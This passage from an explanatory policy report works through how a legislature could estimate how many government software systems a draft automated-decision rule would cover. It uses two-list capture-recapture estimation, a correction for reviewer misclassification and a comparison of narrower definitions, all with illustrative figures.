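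To separate coverage from compliance, someone has to inspect a random sample of companies. The city could ask each one which products it uses, which features it has switched on, what score a candidate needs to get an interview, and how often recruiters overrule the software. Recruiters' accounts of how much a score matters may be unreliable, so inspectors should compare them with records of who got interviews. If nearly all high scorers were invited and nearly all low scorers were rejected, it would be hard to believe that the score was only one factor among several.

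An inventory of this kind before 2023 would have been more informative than one now. It would have shown council members how many employers gave the score decisive weight, and so how much difference the narrow use test made. It would also have provided a baseline, which matters because employers can leave the law's coverage by changing how they weigh a score, without changing their software. If 40 per cent of employers had relied mainly on scores in 2022 and 10 per cent said they did in 2024, the law would have changed either how employers used scores or how they reported using them. With only the later figure, an analyst might conclude that such tools had never been common.

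### Why these cases do not give an error rate

These examples are well known because something about them was odd or contentious, so they do not show that AI rules usually cover the wrong systems. A city that outlaws its own phones makes the news, but a city whose ban covers exactly the systems it intended does not. Suppose there are 200 AI rules, 20 of them cover systems by accident, and journalists report on ten of those 20 (all invented figures). Someone who collected the news stories would find only failures, although the true failure rate was 10 per cent.

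The press is also more likely to report that a rule covers too many systems than too few. San Francisco's mistake affected the city's own employees, who had a reason to speak up and a supervisor who could change the law. When a rule misses a system, the system's owner has no reason to complain, and the people affected may not know the system exists. New York's law attracted attention partly because it requires employers to publish audit results, so researchers could look for them. If it had only required employers to keep audits on file, outsiders would not have noticed how few there were.

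The two bills are even weaker evidence, because neither has taken effect. Nobody can observe how many innocuous tools SB 7 would have covered, or how California's officials would have interpreted its definitions. Opponents have an incentive to read a bill as broadly as possible, and supporters to promise that regulators will be reasonable. The disputes show which words are unclear, but not how often unclear words lead to wrong coverage.

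To estimate how often rules reach more or fewer systems than expected, researchers would need to draw a random sample from a complete list of adopted rules and follow each one for the same period, perhaps three years. They could record amendments to its scope, guidance that excluded a system, and court rulings on coverage. These records would still miss mistakes that nobody corrected. If San Francisco had tolerated the phones without amending its ban, for example, there would be no amendment to count. Researchers would also need to check for themselves whether each rule's text covers some common systems.

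This would have been quick for one narrow group of rules, municipal bans on city agencies' use of facial recognition. EFF counted Brookline as the fifth US municipality to adopt one. In December 2019, a researcher could have read all five texts and checked whether each outlawed a staff phone with Face ID. Five cases are too few for a precise rate, and bans on facial recognition may not resemble rules on hiring or lending. But the check would have included the towns whose bans avoided this mistake.

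## A worked estimate before a rule is adopted

Suppose a state legislature drafts a rule on software that materially influences decisions about benefits, licences and public hiring. Agencies already use such software, and legislators want to know how many systems the draft would cover. All figures for this state and the results calculated from them are illustrative.

The state has no register, so its analysts make one list by surveying the agencies and another by searching contract records. Both lists include any software, old or new, that gives staff a result about a person for one of these decisions, however little weight the result carries. The analysts apply the draft's wording later, so they can keep the lists if legislators change that wording.

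### Step 1: how many systems there are

Agencies report 300 systems in the survey. The analysts find 120 in contract records, and 60 systems are on both lists.

| | In contract records | Not in contract records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the survey | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not in the survey | 60 | Unknown | Unknown |

The analysts therefore know of 360 different systems. To estimate how many are on neither list, they use the contract records to check the survey. Agencies reported 60 of the 120 systems in the contract records, or half. If they also reported half of all systems, the 300 they reported are half of the total:

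*N* = 300 × 120 ÷ 60 = 600

This leaves 240 systems on neither list. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the same formula for deaths recorded in two sources. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses an adjusted version, which is less biased in small samples. The adjusted formula adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 596 systems, with a 95 per cent interval of about 503 to 690.

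That interval accounts only for chance variation. The formula assumes that the set of systems does not change between the two lists, that the analysts match entries correctly, that every system is equally likely to be on a given list, and that being on one list does not make a system more or less likely to be on the other.

Old contracts can break the assumption that the set of systems in use stays the same. If agencies had retired 20 of the 120 contract systems before the survey, they could not have reported those 20, and the estimate without them is 300 × 100 ÷ 60, or 500. Missed matches also make the estimate too high, as *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* notes about its counts in Cambodia.

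Contract records also leave out software that agencies wrote themselves. This doesn't bias the estimate if agencies report in-house and purchased systems at the same rate, because the analysts use the contract records only to measure that rate. If agencies remember the systems they built better than the ones they bought, they reported more than half of all systems, and the estimate of 600 is too high.

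### When both lists include the same systems

A more likely problem is that some systems are likely to appear on both lists and others are unlikely to appear on either. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) describes how such differences can make two lists dependent even if nobody copied one from the other. Suppose the state really has 1,200 systems, of which 240 are well-known products and 960 are obscure tools.

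| | In use | In the survey | In contract records | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known products | 240 | 180 | 72 | 54 |
| Obscure tools | 960 | 120 | 48 | 6 |
| Total | 1,200 | 300 | 120 | 60 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 600, half the true number. Agencies reported 75 per cent of the well-known products but only 12.5 per cent of the obscure tools. The contract records contain mostly well-known products, so the survey looks more complete than it is when compared with them. Analysts who could tell the two groups apart could apply the formula to each and get 240 and 960, but the estimate for obscure tools would be based on only six that appear in both the survey and the contract records.

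The lists can also share a source. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives the example of hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in one database and often also report the case to another. Estimates from such databases are probably too low, and the review recommends using at least three sources. In the invented state, the same problem would arise if purchasing officers answered the survey from their contract files.

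Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this kind of estimate by using incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken on a computer system where the true count was known. With two activity logs and a record of the system's final state, the 95 per cent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. (Another 23 runs failed integrity checks.) With only the activity logs, which lost records in the same outages, an interval from a two-list formula contained it in 10 of the 277. A scan of installed software would be a better third source for the state than another purchasing file, because it would also find free and home-made tools.

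If analysts have only two lists, they can show how the total depends on the link between them. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure the link with an odds ratio. Here, that is the odds that a surveyed system is in the contract records, divided by the same odds for a system missing from the survey. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. The number of systems on neither list is

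odds ratio × 240 × 60 ÷ 60

so an odds ratio of 2 gives 480 unseen systems and a total of 840. The example with 1,200 systems has an odds ratio of 3.5.

The two lists cannot show which odds ratio is right. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that analysts should not give an estimate if they cannot justify an assumption about the missing cases. In that case the state could still report the 360 systems it has found, as a minimum. If its analysts think well-known products dominate both lists, they should present 600 as a low estimate and 840 as a plausible alternative.

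### Step 2: what share the draft covers

The analysts draw 165 of the 360 known systems at random, and reviewers use short descriptions to judge whether the draft rule covers each one. The reviewers cannot decide on 15. They judge that the draft covers 54 of the other 150, or 36 per cent.

Some of these flags are wrong. Experts had earlier tested the reviewers on systems whose correct class was known. The reviewers flagged 95 per cent of the covered systems and correctly left 80 per cent of the uncovered ones unflagged, so they wrongly flagged the other 20 per cent. If *s* is the true share of covered systems, then

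0.36 = 0.95 × *s* + 0.20 × (1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (0.36 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 21.3%

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The correction implies that about 32 of the 150 sampled systems are covered. The reviewers flagged about 30 of those and 24 that the draft does not cover. Across 600 systems, the estimate is 128, compared with 216 without the correction.

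The correction is large because most systems are not covered, which gives the reviewers many chances to raise a false alarm. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) implies that false alarms and missed systems would cancel out only if the draft covered 80 per cent of systems. The correction can be tiny when there are fewer false alarms. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an audit of add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that correctly identified 94 per cent of the harmless ones. The correction raised its estimate of the vulnerable share only from 26.1 to 26.5 per cent.

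The estimate of 128 also assumes that the draft covers the same share of unseen systems as of known ones, although nobody could sample the 240 unseen systems. About 77 of the 128 are known systems and 51 are unseen. If the draft covers only 10 per cent of the unseen systems, the total is about 101.

### How uncertain the 128 is

A different random sample would have given a different share. If the reviewers' error rates are exactly right, the 95 per cent interval is 11 to 32 per cent, or 67 to 189 systems. But the experts measured those rates on a limited number of systems, say 40 covered and 60 uncovered. The formula in Edwards and colleagues adds a term for each rate:

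Variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *s*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m* + (1 − *s*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*r*] ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)²

Here *p* = 0.36 is the flagged share and *n* = 150 is the sample size. In testing, the reviewers correctly classified a share *a* = 0.95 of the *m* = 40 covered systems and a share *b* = 0.80 of the *r* = 60 uncovered ones. The interval widens to 6 to 36 per cent, or 39 to 217 systems. About half of the variance comes from testing the reviewers on only 60 uncovered systems, so testing them on more of those would help about as much as enlarging the main sample.

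Medical studies have the same problem. Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV rate of 5.3 per cent to 2.4 per cent, but the standard error of the corrected rate was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. The study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. For a disease survey in Santa Clara, *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports an interval of 1.1 to 2.0 per cent before allowing for test errors and 0.2 to 3.5 per cent after.

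Including the chance error in the total of 600 barely changes the range, which becomes roughly 35 to 220 systems. Dependence between the lists matters more. If the state has 840 systems rather than 600, the central estimate rises from 128 to 179.

The 15 undecided systems need separate bounds, because a larger sample would contain more of them. The draft covers 32 of 165 systems (19 per cent) if it covers none of the 15, and 47 (28 per cent) if it covers all of them. For 600 systems, the range is 116 to 171. To settle some of the 15, the analysts may only need to ask the agency how staff use a score. For others, the drafters have to decide what "materially influence" means.

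### Step 3: a narrower draft on the same sample

Some legislators propose covering only software that replaces a human decision. California's privacy regulator narrowed its rules on automated decisions in a similar way in 2025. According to the law firm Coblentz, an earlier draft had included tools that "facilitated" decisions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the revised definition, which covers a decision made "without human involvement". A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so a clerk who approves every result unread does not count.

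Hauer and colleagues note that analysts can repeat their classification process when a regulation is about to change. In the invented state, the analysts first need to know which flags were right, so lawyers examine the full records of the 54 flagged systems and confirm that the original draft covers 30 of them. The lawyers then check those 30 against two alternatives, the original draft with an exclusion for fraud prevention and the narrower draft.

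| Confirmed systems in the sample | Original draft | Original draft, excluding fraud prevention | Narrower draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that refuse benefit claims automatically | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fraud scores for benefit claims | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Tools that choose which licence applications get a full check | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Rankings of applicants for public jobs | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Points formulas for licence renewals | 5 | 5 | 2 |
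| Total | 30 | 23 | 10 |

The narrower draft leaves out 20 of the 30 systems. Suppose the legislature took up the issue because caseworkers had relied on a fraud score to suspend valid claims. The narrower draft would leave out that score, because a caseworker with the authority to overrule it looks at each file. It also leaves out all eight tools that choose applications for a full check, although one of these tools may cause an applicant to wait months. Legislators may be content to leave out those eight, but they now know that the draft does so. To cover the fraud score, they could add a clause on any score that leads to suspended payments.

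Copying another state's text can cause the same problem, as the fraud exclusion shows. The Colorado General Assembly excluded "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from its definition of a consequential decision. The clause also mentions controls required by law, so a court might limit the exclusion to those controls. A broad reading would exclude all seven fraud scores in the sample, even with the rest of the draft unchanged.

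Using the same sample for both drafts also makes the comparison more precise, because if the sample happens to contain too many hiring tools, that affects both counts. The narrower draft covers 13 percentage points less of the sample, with a margin of error of about 5 points. With a separate sample of 150 for each draft, the margin would be about 8 points.

The reviewers' error rates may not carry over from one draft of the rule to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers, warns against applying one set of error rates to every model without justification. The same caution makes sense here because "replaces a decision" may be easier to judge than "materially influences" one. Suppose the reviewers flag 24 of the 150 systems, or 16 per cent, under the narrower draft. With the old error rates, the corrected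 share would be −5 per cent, which is impossible. If a new test shows that the reviewers still classify 95 per cent of covered systems correctly, but now also 90 per cent of uncovered ones, the corrected share is 7 per cent, or about 42 of 600 systems.

California's published figures show how much a revision can save, but a legislator could not tell from them whether a particular tool, such as a fraud score, was still covered. The state's privacy agency projected that its May 2025 draft would save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, 64 per cent of the earlier cost, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reports that the projected ten-year cost fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion after the final changes. The May savings also reflect easier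 cybersecurity audits, so they do not measure the effect of the narrower definition alone.

### Step 4: designing the inventory

A sample is enough to compare drafts and set a budget. If each system takes four hours to review, five reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews can finish a sample of 165 systems in less than five weeks, while all 360 would take almost ten. Once the rule applies, the enforcement office will need a full list, because it must know which systems are covered to send notices.

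A language model could classify all 360 systems cheaply while people check a subset. Lee and colleagues point out that the remaining uncertainty then comes almost entirely from the subset. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. If the model has the same error rates as the reviewers, measured on the same 100 test systems, the estimate for the known systems would be accurate to within about 11 percentage points. Experts who made no mistakes could get within 8 points by classifying 100 randomly chosen systems, with no correction needed. If the model were right about 95 per cent of both covered and uncovered systems, the margin would be about 5 points. A state without a model that accurate should pay for a small, careful review by experts.

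A legal duty to report before the rule applies would raise the survey's response rate, though agencies could still read the definition narrowly or overlook features of their software. The form should therefore ask about functions, such as whether staff see a score before they refuse a claim, and leave the legal classification to the analysts. Colorado's law requires developers to keep records such as version numbers and change logs for at least three years and to tell their customers about material updates. These duties would help keep a list current, but they apply only to covered tools and only from January 2027, so a legislature still choosing its definition needs a separate, broader reporting duty.

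An inventory can count systems whose details are confidential. Colorado lets developers withhold trade secrets from the organisations that use their tools, but developers must tell those organisations that they have done so. A state inventory could similarly publish an entry such as "one benefits tool, details withheld", so that analysts could count the system, and give the full record to an auditor, who could classify it.

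At $80 an hour, reviewing 165 systems costs about $53,000, not including the time agencies spend on the survey. If compliance costs $20,000 per system, it would total about $2.6 million under the original draft and about $840,000 under the narrower one. The difference is more than thirty times the cost of the review.

The list also goes out of date. If agencies retire 10 per cent of their systems each year and add new ones equal to 15 per cent, the state will have about 660 systems after two years, and more than a quarter of them will be missing from even a perfect original list. Updates can also change whether the rule covers a system, for example by adding a ranking feature to software already on the list. Reviewing a small new sample each year, drawn partly from recent purchases and updates, would show how quickly the estimate is changing and would cost less than a new inventory.

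### Should an urgent rule wait?

The main objection to taking an inventory first is that people may be harmed in the meantime. If a faulty score is stopping people's benefits, they need the payments now. Opponents of a rule can also use an inventory to delay it, because there is always another agency to survey or another definition to test. Some decisions don't depend on the count. A legislature that considers automatic refusal of benefits unacceptable would ban it whether ten agencies do it or a hundred.

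Supporters of an inventory can reply that a sample takes weeks and that analysts can review it while legislators hold hearings. San Francisco could have checked a list of its phones and discovered that its facial recognition ban covered staff iPhones. Errors in a rule's scope cause delays too, because the legislature has to amend the text and agencies may spend months complying with duties nobody meant to impose.

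The reply is weaker if the state has no list to sample from. Reviewing 165 systems may take five weeks, but a survey of every agency could take several months. The analysts could start with the 120 systems in the state's existing contract records. That would quickly reveal some unclear wording in the rule, but it would leave out tools that agencies built themselves and could not give a reliable total.

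A small random sample can also miss a rare but dangerous tool. If one system in a hundred is of a certain kind, a sample of 150 from a large population has about a 22 per cent chance of containing none. The analysts should also ask benefits lawyers, unions and complaints offices which tools have caused trouble, and test the draft rule on those. They should leave these tools out of the estimated percentage, because people chose them for being harmful.

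The legislature already knows about the fraud score, so it can suspend that tool by name immediately. For the other systems, it can use the weeks before the vote to compare drafts on a sample, and require agencies to report their systems before the rest of the rule takes effect. If the harm is too widespread to wait that long, it can adopt the broader draft now and set a date to review its scope. Some harmless tools would then be covered for a while, which is reasonable if the alternative is to leave people without benefits they are owed.
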